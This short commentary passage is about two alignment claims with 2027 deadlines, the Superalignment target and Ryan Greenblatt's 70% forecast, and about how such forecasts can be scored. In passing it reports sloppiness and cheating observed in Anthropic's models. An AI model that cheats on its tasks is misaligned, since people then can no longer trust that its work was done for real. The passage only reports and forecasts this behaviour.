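Two claims about alignment have deadlines in 2027, the Superalignment target and a forecast by Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the sloppiness and cheating he saw in Anthropic's models would be much less of a problem within a year. Because his forecast has a probability and a date, it is easier to score than almost any other claim about alignment, though someone other than Greenblatt should probably score it.
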